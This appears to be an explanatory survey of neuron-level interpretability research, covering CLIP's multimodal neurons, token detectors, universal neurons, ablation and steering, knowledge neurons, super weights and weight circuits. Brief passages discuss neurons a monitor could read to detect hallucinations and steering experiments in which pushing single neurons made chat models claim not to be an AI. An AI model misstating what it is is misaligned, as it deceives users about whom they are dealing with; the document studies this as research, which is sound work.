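*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. The paper examined the half of the model that processes images, mainly its last convolutional layer, using top-activating images, feature visualization, and pictures of printed English words. One neuron responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and the printed word "spider". The paper called such neurons multimodal and compared them to the human brain cell that responded to Halle Berry's face and written name. A face detector in the older network InceptionV1, by contrast, responds to photographs but hardly at all to drawings or text.

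Goh and colleagues measured a Donald Trump neuron most carefully, collecting about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and labelling them by hand. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Photographs of associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly, and rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. pushed it below zero. Over its full range, the neuron is closer to a scale of association with Trump than to the detector for one man that a list of top images would have suggested. The team likewise prefers to think of these neurons as responding to topics.

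To estimate how common clear cases were, they sampled 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% polysemantic but with recognizable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. A stricter judge might have counted fewer as interpretable. The Spider-Man neuron, for example, also responds to real spiders.

Many things that CLIP recognizes have no neuron of their own. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the model represents the vast majority of people with combinations of neurons. Trump was the only person with a dedicated neuron in every CLIP model the team examined. They suspect that a person is more likely to get one if they appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions, but chance also plays a part. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* adds that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but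 the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron or a sensible combination of neurons, such as "California" plus "city".

The training task may explain why these neurons respond to both a photograph of something and the word for it. Feucht and Bau point out that CLIP has to relate images to the meaning of their captions to succeed at that task, which makes the comparison with the brain less striking. The same ability lets written words mislead CLIP. When the researchers overlaid the word "iPod" repeatedly on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5% confidence.

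### Dead neurons, word detectors and positions

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for much simpler behaviour in OPT, Meta's family of transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either zero or positive, and the researchers recorded only whether it was positive.

Many neurons never activated on a sample of more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, legal documents and other text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were "dead" in this sense. Nearly all dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample, so the count is an upper limit on how many are truly useless.

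Among the live neurons in the first half, the team found token detectors. To qualify, a neuron had to meet three conditions:

1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. It is active at least 95% of the time when one of its detected tokens appears.
3. The tokens that meet the second condition together account for at least 95% of its activations.

This test is unusually strict because it limits both false positives and false negatives. The detected tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, only about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons. The detectors in each layer mostly respond to different tokens from those in earlier layers, so together they cover over 10,000 tokens. Voita and colleagues found similar detectors, which they call n-gram neurons, for sequences of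 two or three tokens.

More than 80% of the token detectors have output weights that point away from the tokens that activate them. For example, one that responds to "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" as the next token and lowers the score of "weather". The residual stream starts as a representation of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one, so these neurons may help remove information about the current token that is no longer needed.

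Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. To find them, Voita and colleagues calculated how much knowing the position tells us about whether the neuron is active:

I = the average over positions of [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Here p is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at a given position, and q is its share over all positions. If a neuron is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second, then q is 0.5 and I is log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. The researchers kept neurons with I above 0.05, a threshold low enough to include a neuron active on 66% of tokens in the first half and 34% in the second. Some of the neurons they found had much clearer patterns. Ten neurons in the second layer of the smallest model switch on and off at regular intervals, each shifted relative to the others, so that together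 they cover every position. These patterns disappear in the larger models, which seem to represent exact position less directly.

The findings are hard to apply to newer models with gated layers and Swish, because their activations are rarely exactly zero. A researcher has to choose a threshold for "active", and the number of dead neurons depends on that choice. Even within OPT, the 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because its normalization steps are in a different place from those of the other models.

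### Language-specific neurons

Multilingual models raise the question of whether some neurons serve only one language. In 2024 Tang and colleagues proposed a measure called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, to pick them out. For each language, it uses the proportion of tokens on which the neuron is active. It divides these proportions by their total to get shares q₁, q₂ and so on, and calculates their entropy:

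H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₙ ln qₙ)

Low entropy means the neuron's activity is concentrated in few languages. Suppose a neuron is active on 8% of French tokens, 1% of English ones and 1% of Chinese ones. Dividing each rate by their total gives shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 0.64. If the neuron were equally active in all three languages, the entropy would be 1.10, the maximum. Because the shares don't reflect how active the neuron is overall, a neuron a thousand times less active could get the same score. The measure therefore needs a separate requirement that the neuron be reasonably active in at least one language.

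LAPE was less successful with programming languages. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and switched off the neurons it picked for each language. The model's score was the share of programming problems for which at least one of its three attempts passed all the tests. Switching off the "JavaScript" neurons raised its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 47.1%. Switching off the "Python" neurons lowered its Python score from 46.3% to 42.8%, but lowered its JavaScript score much more, to 26.0%. Yin and colleagues suggest that shared constructs such as loops, and overlapping names and operators, interfere with LAPE.

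Yin and colleagues instead score each neuron by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation would change the model's prediction error. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its average score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other. They report that switching off the selected neurons sharply reduced performance in the intended language and had little effect on the others. In Llama, the method found 4,656 neurons for Python but only 315 for Go. Languages that produce stronger activations automatically get higher scores, so the difference doesn't show that the model uses fifteen times as much capacity for Python. Yin and colleagues also use "neuron" for units in the attention layers, so their counts are not directly comparable with those for MLP neurons.

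### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron's function depends on the random values from which training starts, explaining it tells us about only one model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ran the models on the same 100 million tokens and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons from different models.

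The best match among tens of thousands of candidates will often have a high correlation by chance, so the researchers subtract a baseline. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which follows the same method, multiplies the other model's layer of activations by a random matrix to mix its neurons together, then finds the highest correlation between the original neuron and any of the resulting directions. The excess correlation is the real match minus this baseline. If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 and the baseline is 0.2, the excess is 0.6. The 2025 paper calls a neuron universal if the excess is above 0.5.

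Because of the baseline, this tests the neuron axes in particular. If two models represented the same information but divided it among their neurons arbitrarily, real neurons would match across the models no better than mixed directions do.

Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 MLP neurons, that would be about 370 to 1,840 neurons. Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations and fell into a few families. Some appeared to have standard functions, such as switching off an attention head, making the model more or less certain of its next token, or ruling out a set of next tokens.

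The small share may understate how much the models have in common, because the test requires one neuron to match one neuron. If a neuron in one model does a job that two neurons share in another, it may fail the test even though both models do the same thing. The remaining 95% to 99% of neurons could therefore include many whose features recur in other models in a different arrangement, as well as neurons whose features are found in only one model. The models also shared an architecture, so we can't tell from this result whether the same neurons would appear in a different one, such as Llama. Anyone who repeats the test on gated models will need to count strong negative correlations too, because the sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary.

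### Naming the neurons in one layer

Most studies search a whole model for neurons of a particular kind. In the preprint *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) instead tried to account for all 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. He names 27 of them and describes the other 3,040 or so as entangled, meaning he could not interpret them individually.

The account centres on neuron 2123. Its activation is above 1.0 on 11.3% of tokens, often fragments of words, where the model's prediction of the next token is very uncertain. Balogh sorts 19 other neurons into groups by how often they are active on those tokens. Five neurons, including 2123, make up a "core" that pushes the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and". Ten "differentiators" mostly suppress wrong candidates, and five "specialists" respond to boundaries such as the end of a paragraph. The remaining seven of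 the 27 are "consensus" neurons, which are active on most ordinary text. The number of active consensus neurons indicates whether the layer is helping. On average, the layer raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 when none of them is active and lowers it by 0.020 when all seven are.

The labels given to individual neurons have weaker support. Balogh labels one consensus neuron "clausal continuation", but it is active on 88.4% of all tokens, so it is barely selective. The evidence for such labels is mostly lists of tokens on which a neuron is more or less active than usual, rather than tests of whether the label predicts the neuron's activity on new text. The core neurons are nearly always active together. For one pair, both are active on 99.8% of the tokens on which either is. Balogh notes that two unrelated neurons, each active 95% of the time, would reach only about 90%.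 But the 99.8% overlap could still be due to chance, because two unrelated neurons that were each active 99.9% of the time would reach it, and he gives the core neurons' rates only as 90% to 100%.

Removing the named neurons also affects the model less than their description suggests. Setting all 20 in the first three groups to zero raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.1%. Removing the specialists lowered perplexity slightly, and removing neuron 2123 alone changed it by less than 0.1%. Balogh accepts that neuron 2123 indicates what the layer is doing but doesn't control it. He also applied an earlier method for finding neurons that store particular facts. On average, about 7 of the top 20 neurons it picked out in this layer for each prompt were among his 27. He studied only one small model, using only text from Wikipedia, and found no comparable structure in the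 eleven earlier layers.

### Truth and hallucination

Recent searches have shifted from neurons linked to words and topics to neurons linked to the quality of a model's answers. Researchers use terms such as "truth neurons" and "H-neurons" for neurons whose activity correlates with true answers and with hallucinations, respectively. Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. Such neurons would be valuable because a monitor could read their activity while the model is answering.

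However, a neuron can predict errors without representing truth. Models make more mistakes about obscure people than famous ones, so a neuron that responded to rare names would help predict hallucinations even if it did not represent whether the model's answer was correct. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the neuron's activity on true and false answers about equally obscure subjects.

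Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, describe further problems with searches for neurons that support a given ability. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck, and the search then credits neurons that had no real part in the answer. A neuron may also raise the probability of the wrong answers as much as that of the correct one. To address these problems, they ask each question three times with the options in a different order, and score neurons by how much they favour the correct option over the other three. They also look for "bad" neurons that make correct answers less likely, and discard any neuron that helps on some examples and hurts on others. They tested the method on LLaMA 2 and Baichuan 2, with tasks such as sentiment classification and commonsense reasoning. They chose the neurons using only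 five examples per task, so there is a considerable risk that some were selected by chance.

### The selection problem

Researchers mostly publish the neurons they could explain. A neuron that responds to Spider-Man makes a better illustration than one that responds weakly to a hundred unrelated things, so the literature contains far more examples of the first kind. The number of published examples is therefore very weak evidence of how common explainable neurons are.

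Searching a large model for a chosen concept can also turn up neurons that match it by chance. Suppose a researcher has 50 true statements and 50 false ones, and checks whether each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B is active on the true ones and inactive on the false ones. If every neuron were unrelated to truth and had an even chance of classifying each statement correctly, about 18 would still classify at least 70 of the 100 correctly and could be mistaken for truth neurons. Testing these neurons on new statements would rule out most of them, so a result on the same data used for the search is weak evidence.

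Each of these studies counts only neurons that passed a particular test, so the small shares they report can understate how many neurons have a clear meaning. Token detectors make up about 0.2% of the largest OPT model's neurons, universal neurons 1% to 5% of GPT-2's, and Balogh's named neurons 0.9% of one layer. A neuron that responded perfectly to legal language would fail the test for token detectors.

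To estimate how common interpretable neurons are, researchers need to choose neurons at random, decide in advance what counts as an explanation, and report failures as well as successes. Of the studies here, Goh and colleagues' check of 50 neurons comes closest to doing this, but it covered one kind of layer in a vision model, and the people who discovered the neurons also judged them.

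## Does changing one neuron change what the model does?

A neuron can respond reliably to something without affecting what the model does. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 is active whenever the text is in French, but its output weights point in a direction that no later layer uses. Its activation would be a reliable sign of French, but the model would produce the same text without it.

Researchers test what a neuron does by changing its activation while the model is running and comparing the output with the normal one. They may be testing any of three claims. A neuron is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. Its role is specific if changing it affects that behaviour but not others. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the other two.

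### Ablation and steering

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. Suppose the activation is 8 on the sentence being tested and averages 1 over a large body of text. Zero ablation replaces the 8 with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with 1. Resample ablation replaces it with the neuron's activation on another randomly chosen input, perhaps 0.3. Researchers repeat this with many inputs and average the results.

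The choice of replacement value matters because zero isn't always neutral. If a neuron's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1, it carries almost no information about the input, but training adapted the later layers to a value of about 5. Setting the neuron to zero could therefore do a lot of damage, while setting it to its mean would do almost none. The mean can also be a value the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on 95% of inputs and at 20 on the rest has a mean of 1. Resampling always uses a value the neuron does take, although that value may not fit the activations around it.

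*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that mean ablation damaged an image classifier considerably more than zero ablation did. The network used ReLU, so many of its units may have been at zero on most inputs, which would make zero the more natural replacement.

Steering raises or lowers a neuron's activation instead of removing its information. Some researchers add a constant at every token position. Li and colleagues double the activation to "excite" a neuron and set it to zero to "silence" it. Doubling has no effect on an inactive neuron, whereas adding a constant activates it on text where it would normally be inactive. If steering produces a behaviour, the neuron's output is sufficient for that behaviour in that context, but the model may not use the neuron when it produces the behaviour without steering. Ablation can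 show that a model needs a neuron on certain inputs, but not that activating the neuron would be enough to produce the behaviour.

Neither method alone shows that the selected neurons are specific to the task. Removing any thousand neurons is likely to do some harm, so researchers also need to remove the same number at random, preferably several times, and check that removing the selected ones does more harm. They also need to measure unrelated abilities. An improvement is often more informative than a loss, because far fewer changes improve a model than damage it. Li and colleagues therefore test for both. If they have identified the neurons correctly, exciting the "good" ones and silencing the "bad" ones should raise the model's score on the task, and doing the reverse should lower it.

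### Are selective neurons more important?

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to ask whether a network depends most on the neurons that are easiest to describe. They studied a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each unit (a neuron or, in the convolutional networks, a channel) they calculated a class selectivity index:

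s = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 8/10, or 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images rose.

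In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In the network for colour photographs it was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more harm. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on studying highly selective units may be misleading.

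That conclusion is somewhat broader than the evidence. A channel that detects horizontal edges helps to recognize almost every class, so it would have a low selectivity index even though it responds to one clear feature. This may be why the less selective units mattered more in early layers. The team acknowledged that they had tested selectivity only for classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that another 2018 experiment, by Ukita, found that removing the units most selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective ones. A unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to its importance, but other properties of its responses may be better guides.

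### Why removing a neuron may do nothing

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) notes that removing a single neuron from such classifiers usually has little effect on accuracy. Those neurons may still be useful. Suppose a network picks the right answer as long as that answer's score leads the next best by at least 2, and two neurons each contribute 3 to a lead of 6. Removing either one leaves a lead of 3, so neither looks necessary. Removing both eliminates the lead, an effect that an experiment removing neurons one at a time would miss.

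Redundancy of this kind probably affected the results on selectivity. Researchers who repeated the test in 2018 confirmed that selective units matter no more than others when removed one at a time. But when they removed units cumulatively, the results suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts.

Training can also encourage redundancy directly. Dropout, for example, switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues trained digit networks with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. Removing units from the finished networks barely affected accuracy on the training images until the share removed exceeded the dropout fraction. Beyond that point, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, deteriorated much faster than the others. Morcos and colleagues' explanation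 is that copying the same information to several places makes a network robust to dropout, but training doesn't encourage more copies than that requires.

The rest of a network can also compensate immediately for an ablated neuron. If the neuron was inhibiting a later one, the later one becomes more active. In a transformer, normalization rescales the residual stream before each layer, so removing a large contribution makes the remaining ones relatively stronger. For all these reasons, a small effect from a single ablation is weak evidence that a neuron has no function. This is one reason some researchers look for circuits of around 200 neurons instead of testing neurons separately.

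Ablation also can't show what a network needed during training. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by penalizing class selectivity while the networks trained. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reports that the networks didn't need class-selective units, and that learning them sometimes made performance worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity does matter in the first passes through the training data. A neuron could therefore be important early in training but dispensable in the finished network.

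### Knowledge neurons

For language models, Dai and colleagues made a stronger claim in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They argued that a handful of MLP neurons express a particular fact, such as the capital of Canada. To find them, they took fill-in-the-blank prompts for the fact and gave each neuron an attribution score:

α = A × ∫₀¹ P′(γA) dγ

where A is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, P(a) is the probability the model gives the correct word when the activation is a, and P′ is the slope of P. The formula adds up the slopes as the activation rises from zero to A. With everything else held fixed, the total is simply P(A) − P(0), the probability lost when the neuron is set to zero. If the model gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 without the neuron, the score is 0.15.

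The method keeps neurons that, on most of the fact's prompts, score at least 20% of the highest score. Dai and colleagues found that suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the correct word and amplifying them raised it. Given what the score measures, a fall on the same prompts was almost guaranteed. The small changes in the probabilities of other words are more informative.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by applying the same search to grammar. BERT was given 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". One neuron in layer 10 had high scores for both "this" and "that", and one in layer 9 had high scores for "these" and "those". The search therefore linked a grammatical distinction to two neurons as readily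 as it had linked a fact to neurons.

The small number of neurons is partly a result of how the search works. As Niu and colleagues describe it, the search first keeps neurons that pass the 20% test on at least 70% of the prompts. It then raises or lowers that 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until two to five neurons remain. Finding two to five neurons is therefore not evidence that the model stores a fact or a rule of grammar in so few places.

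Niu and colleagues also found that changing the neurons shifted the probabilities of words but seldom changed which word was most probable. They tested a related method, ROME, which edits MLP weights instead of activations. If an edit makes the model output Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also output Canada as the country whose capital is Rome, and the edit should still work when a word is replaced by a synonym. ROME's edits failed both tests. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

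The dispute is partly about what to call knowledge. The grammar neurons are not much of an objection, because *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* had said that its method should work for other kinds of knowledge. The weak effect on the model's answers is a more serious problem. If a few neurons held a fact, suppressing them should usually make the model answer wrongly. A small change in probability suggests that they are among many contributors.

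### Specific damage or general damage?

Removing more neurons has much larger effects, but these are not always easier to interpret. In a study of code models, Yin and colleagues used the language measure LAPE to select 14,304 "language-agnostic" units in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.044% of the total by their count. When they set all of these units to zero, the model solved no programming problems in any of five languages.

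The scores don't establish that these units hold what the model knows about programming in general, because they cover only programming problems, and a model that could no longer write a coherent sentence would also get zero. Yin and colleagues don't compare this set with random units, but they do for a similar set of 12,087 units, selected with their own measure based on activations and gradients. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved in at least one of three attempts, with a much smaller set of "Go" units for comparison.

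| Units set to zero | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| 12,087 "language-agnostic" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12,087 random | 14.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 12.4 |
| 315 "Go" | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| 315 random | 42.7 | 53.7 | 48.2 | 32.9 | 42.7 |

Removing 12,087 random units reduced the scores by between 54% and 77%, so the number of units removed can explain more than half of the collapse. Removing the selected units did more damage, but Yin and colleagues chose them for being highly active in every language, and setting a highly active unit to zero disturbs the model more than zeroing a less active one. A fairer control would use random units with similar average activations, and a test of ordinary English would show whether the damage was confined to code. The scores of zero show that the model needs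 these units for something, but general damage explains them at least as well as a loss of stored programming knowledge does.

The Go units are much better evidence of specificity. Removing only 315 of them cut the Go score from 34.8% to 4.3% but left the Java, Python and JavaScript scores about the same. Removing 315 random units barely affected the Go score. Some of the paper's other sets were less selective. For example, removing the "Python" units reduced the JavaScript score by 78%, compared with 9% for random units.

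### One weight that a model can't do without

Removing a single weight can damage a model as much as removing thousands of neurons. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found one such weight in Llama-7B. It connects neuron 7003 in the third MLP layer to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. Setting it to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. As a control, removing the 7,000 other largest weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy only to 69.2% and raised perplexity only to 6.1.

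Super weights are easiest to find through the activations they produce. In Llama-7B, neuron 7003 has an unusually large activation, which the super weight multiplies into an enormous value at one coordinate of the residual stream. This value appears at the same position for every prompt and stays the same size through all later layers. Removing the weight shrinks the value by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the value, accuracy recovered to about 50%, so the value accounts for a little over 40% of the lost accuracy.

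Without the weight, the model puts far too much probability on very common tokens. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability. With the weight removed, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, removing the weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold.

Nearly everything the model does depends on the super weight. The value it creates is the same for every prompt, so that value gives later layers no information about the current text. Earlier researchers had described such values as working like a bias, the learned constant in a neuron's sum. Similarly, a model can depend heavily on the neuron that is always near 5, even though its activation represents nothing in the input.

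Nearly two years later, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They removed one to six weights from each of five models, at the positions Yu and colleagues had published, and all five models collapsed. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000.

In five other models, removing two weights had no measurable effect, and the paper says that the phenomenon is not universal. But for these models the researchers picked the largest weights, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that size alone doesn't identify a super weight. One of the unaffected models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a close relative of Llama-3-8B, which collapsed. It is more likely that the search missed the right weights. To show that a model has no super weights, someone would have to look for the spikes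 in activation and find none.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried to improve OLMo-1B by training only its super weights. Accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64%, although they ran this comparison only once. This suggests that the weights a model can't do without are not always good ones to train.

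### Pushing one neuron at a time

Steering experiments also need random controls, and their results depend heavily on the size of the push. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, define that size relative to the residual stream. To the neuron's activation they add

Δa = d × m / ‖w‖

where d is the dose, m is the typical length of the stream's vector after that layer, and ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's vector of output weights. If m is 10 and ‖w‖ is 0.5, a dose of 0.3 raises the activation by 6. The neuron then adds an extra vector of length 3 to the stream, 30% of the stream's typical length, at every token position.

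The pair wanted to control how emotionally distant a chatbot character in Qwen3.5-4B sounded. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages and looked for neurons whose activations differed most between the two. After trying several candidates, they chose neuron 7515 in layer 9. Three language models then rated the character's replies for distance on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which neuron had been steered. Replies from the unsteered model averaged 1.1 to 1.2, depending on the rater. Steering neuron 7515 at a dose of 0.3 raised the average to between 2.6 and 3.0, while the same dose applied to three random neurons in that layer gave averages between 1.2 and 2.0.

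The chosen neuron therefore had a larger effect than the random ones, but part of the effect wasn't specific to it. By one rater's scores, the most effective random neuron produced nearly half the increase that the chosen neuron did. Three random neurons are also too few to show how unusual the chosen neuron is among the 9,216 in its layer. In a blind comparison, a human reviewer judged many of the replies to be about equally distant.

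Steering also had side effects. The unsteered character correctly answered 9 times 6 in all three trials, but at a dose of 0.3 it did so only once, and some replies were along the lines of "Who cares about math". At 0.5 the replies became vaguer instead of colder. Chawla and Dhiman also tried four published recipes for steering with one neuron. One, meant to make the character act like a partner, mostly inserted the word "partner", and another produced repetitive nonsense. *DPN-LE*, which studies groups of neurons linked to personality, similarly reports that existing methods for editing such neurons change the model's personality but lower its general performance, apparently because the same neurons also support general knowledge.

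A much larger experiment, published online in October 2026, tested a chat model with 442,368 MLP neurons. It pushed each neuron alone, first up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off-topic. Because each neuron was tested twice, between 3.9% and 7.7% of neurons produced such a claim at least once.

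These replies show that changing one neuron can change something as basic as what a model says it is. They are weaker evidence about what the neurons normally do. A large push adds a neuron's output vector to the residual stream at a strength the neuron may never reach by itself, and on a question that might not normally activate it. The later layers then process a combination of values that may never have occurred in training. The reply depends on how those layers react to the added vector, not on which inputs usually activate the neuron.

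If changing a neuron makes a model claim to be a sailor, the neuron doesn't necessarily represent sailors. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes steering Llama 3.3 70B away from its usual assistant character along a direction in its activations. After a role-play prompt, the unsteered model said it was a large language model while also claiming to be an engineer. The steered model denied being a language model. Many different changes to the activations could weaken the assistant character in this way, and the rest of the network would then supply some other identity.

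To test whether a persona is related to a neuron's ordinary function, researchers could reduce the push until the activation is within the range the neuron reaches on real text, and see whether the persona still appears. They could also check whether text that naturally activates the neuron concerns the persona, and whether ablating the neuron makes the model worse at playing it. Pushes of the same size in random directions, not tied to any one neuron, would show how often disturbance alone makes a model misstate its identity.

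## What can be read from the weights between neurons?

A neuron's weights can help explain how the network arrives at the neuron's activation and by what route the neuron affects the output. Activations show only when a neuron is active, and ablation and steering show only what happens when a researcher switches it off or otherwise changes its activation. A neuron's incoming weights show which earlier units raise its activation and which lower it, and its outgoing weights show what it raises or lowers. Weights also stay the same whichever texts or images a researcher uses to study the network, whereas the apparent meaning of BERT's neuron 221 changed with the dataset.

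A weight of 0.7 between two neurons means little to someone who doesn't know what either neuron responds to. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare the problem to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights are like the instructions, and the neurons are like the registers that hold intermediate values, which need names before the instructions make sense. Voss and colleagues used feature visualizations as the names. The first-layer weights of an image network can be read without this step because they apply directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Researchers had often published pictures of first-layer weights but had seldom looked at those in later layers.

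### Curves and cars in InceptionV1

An early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of ten neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Most of their input comes from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues examined the five-by-five grid of weights between a simple curve detector and a later one with the same orientation. The large positive weights are arranged in a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron is therefore most active when the simpler detector detects a piece of curve at each point along that curve.

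A made-up grid shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose five cells along the curve have weights of 0.5 and the other twenty have weights of −0.1. If the simple detector has an activation of 2 at all five cells on the curve, it adds 5 × 0.5 × 2 = 5 to the later neuron's sum. If it instead has an activation of 2 at one cell on the curve and four off it, it adds 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Both images contain the same number of curve pieces, but the pieces have almost no effect when most of them are off the curve.

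The signs of the weights fit the same explanation. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve, so an edge that bends the wrong way lowers the later neuron's activation. The pattern of weights also rotates with the orientation of the later neuron. Convolution forces a network to use the same weights at every position in an image, but the architecture doesn't require rotated copies for different orientations, so this regularity is unlikely to be an accident. The outgoing weights also make sense, since they lead to detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

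*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested its account of the circuit by building an artificial version. A small program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, from edges through lines to curves, without copying the trained values. The artificial neurons responded to synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations in approximately the same way as the trained ones. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of a few diagrams, because a mistaken account of the mechanism would probably have produced neurons that didn't detect curves. The artificial neurons worked less well on colours and textures, so the account covers the main mechanism but leaves out some of what the trained weights do.

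The curve circuit has about 50,000 weights, and researchers could describe it briefly only because it is so symmetrical. Someone who understands the weights for one orientation nearly understands them for all ten. The known family of curve neurons was also incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors, which fill gaps between the known orientations and don't appear when one examines neurons individually.

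A later layer contains a neuron that detects cars, and its largest incoming weights come from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Windows raise its activation in the upper part of the area it covers and reduce it in the lower part. Wheels do the opposite, and car bodies raise it mostly in the lower part. A list of the photographs that activate the neuron most couldn't have shown this, because nearly all photographs of cars have the windows above the wheels. The list would look the same if the neuron only counted car parts.

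Voss and colleagues checked the arrangement without picking out individual detectors. At each position in the grid, they treated the weights from all the earlier neurons as a single direction and synthesized an image for it. The images broadly showed windows above wheels. This method gives a good overview but would blur the result if one position responded to several different things.

Negative weights are important in a larger circuit that recognizes dogs' heads. Two mirrored sets of neurons, spanning three layers, detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Both then excite neurons that respond to a head facing either way. A simpler network could have recognized dogs' heads by detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, and the images that most excite the final neurons would do little to show which design a network used. When the researchers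 removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right, as expected from the circuit.

These circuits are among the clearest anyone has found, so they are a poor guide to how readable a typical neuron's weights are. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many of the smaller incoming weights, even for the curve detectors.

### Keys, values and the vocabulary

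*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) proposed treating the input weights of a transformer's MLP neuron as a key and its output weights as a value. The better the current text matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the residual stream. In a gated layer, each neuron has two keys. The comparison with computer memory is loose, because a computer looks up one entry at a time, while an MLP layer combines many values at once, and the result needn't match any single neuron's value.

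A neuron's output vector can't be drawn as a picture, so researchers compare it with words. In its last step, a transformer computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's vector. Vocabulary projection takes the dot product of the neuron's output vector with the same token vectors to show which tokens' scores the neuron directly raises or lowers.

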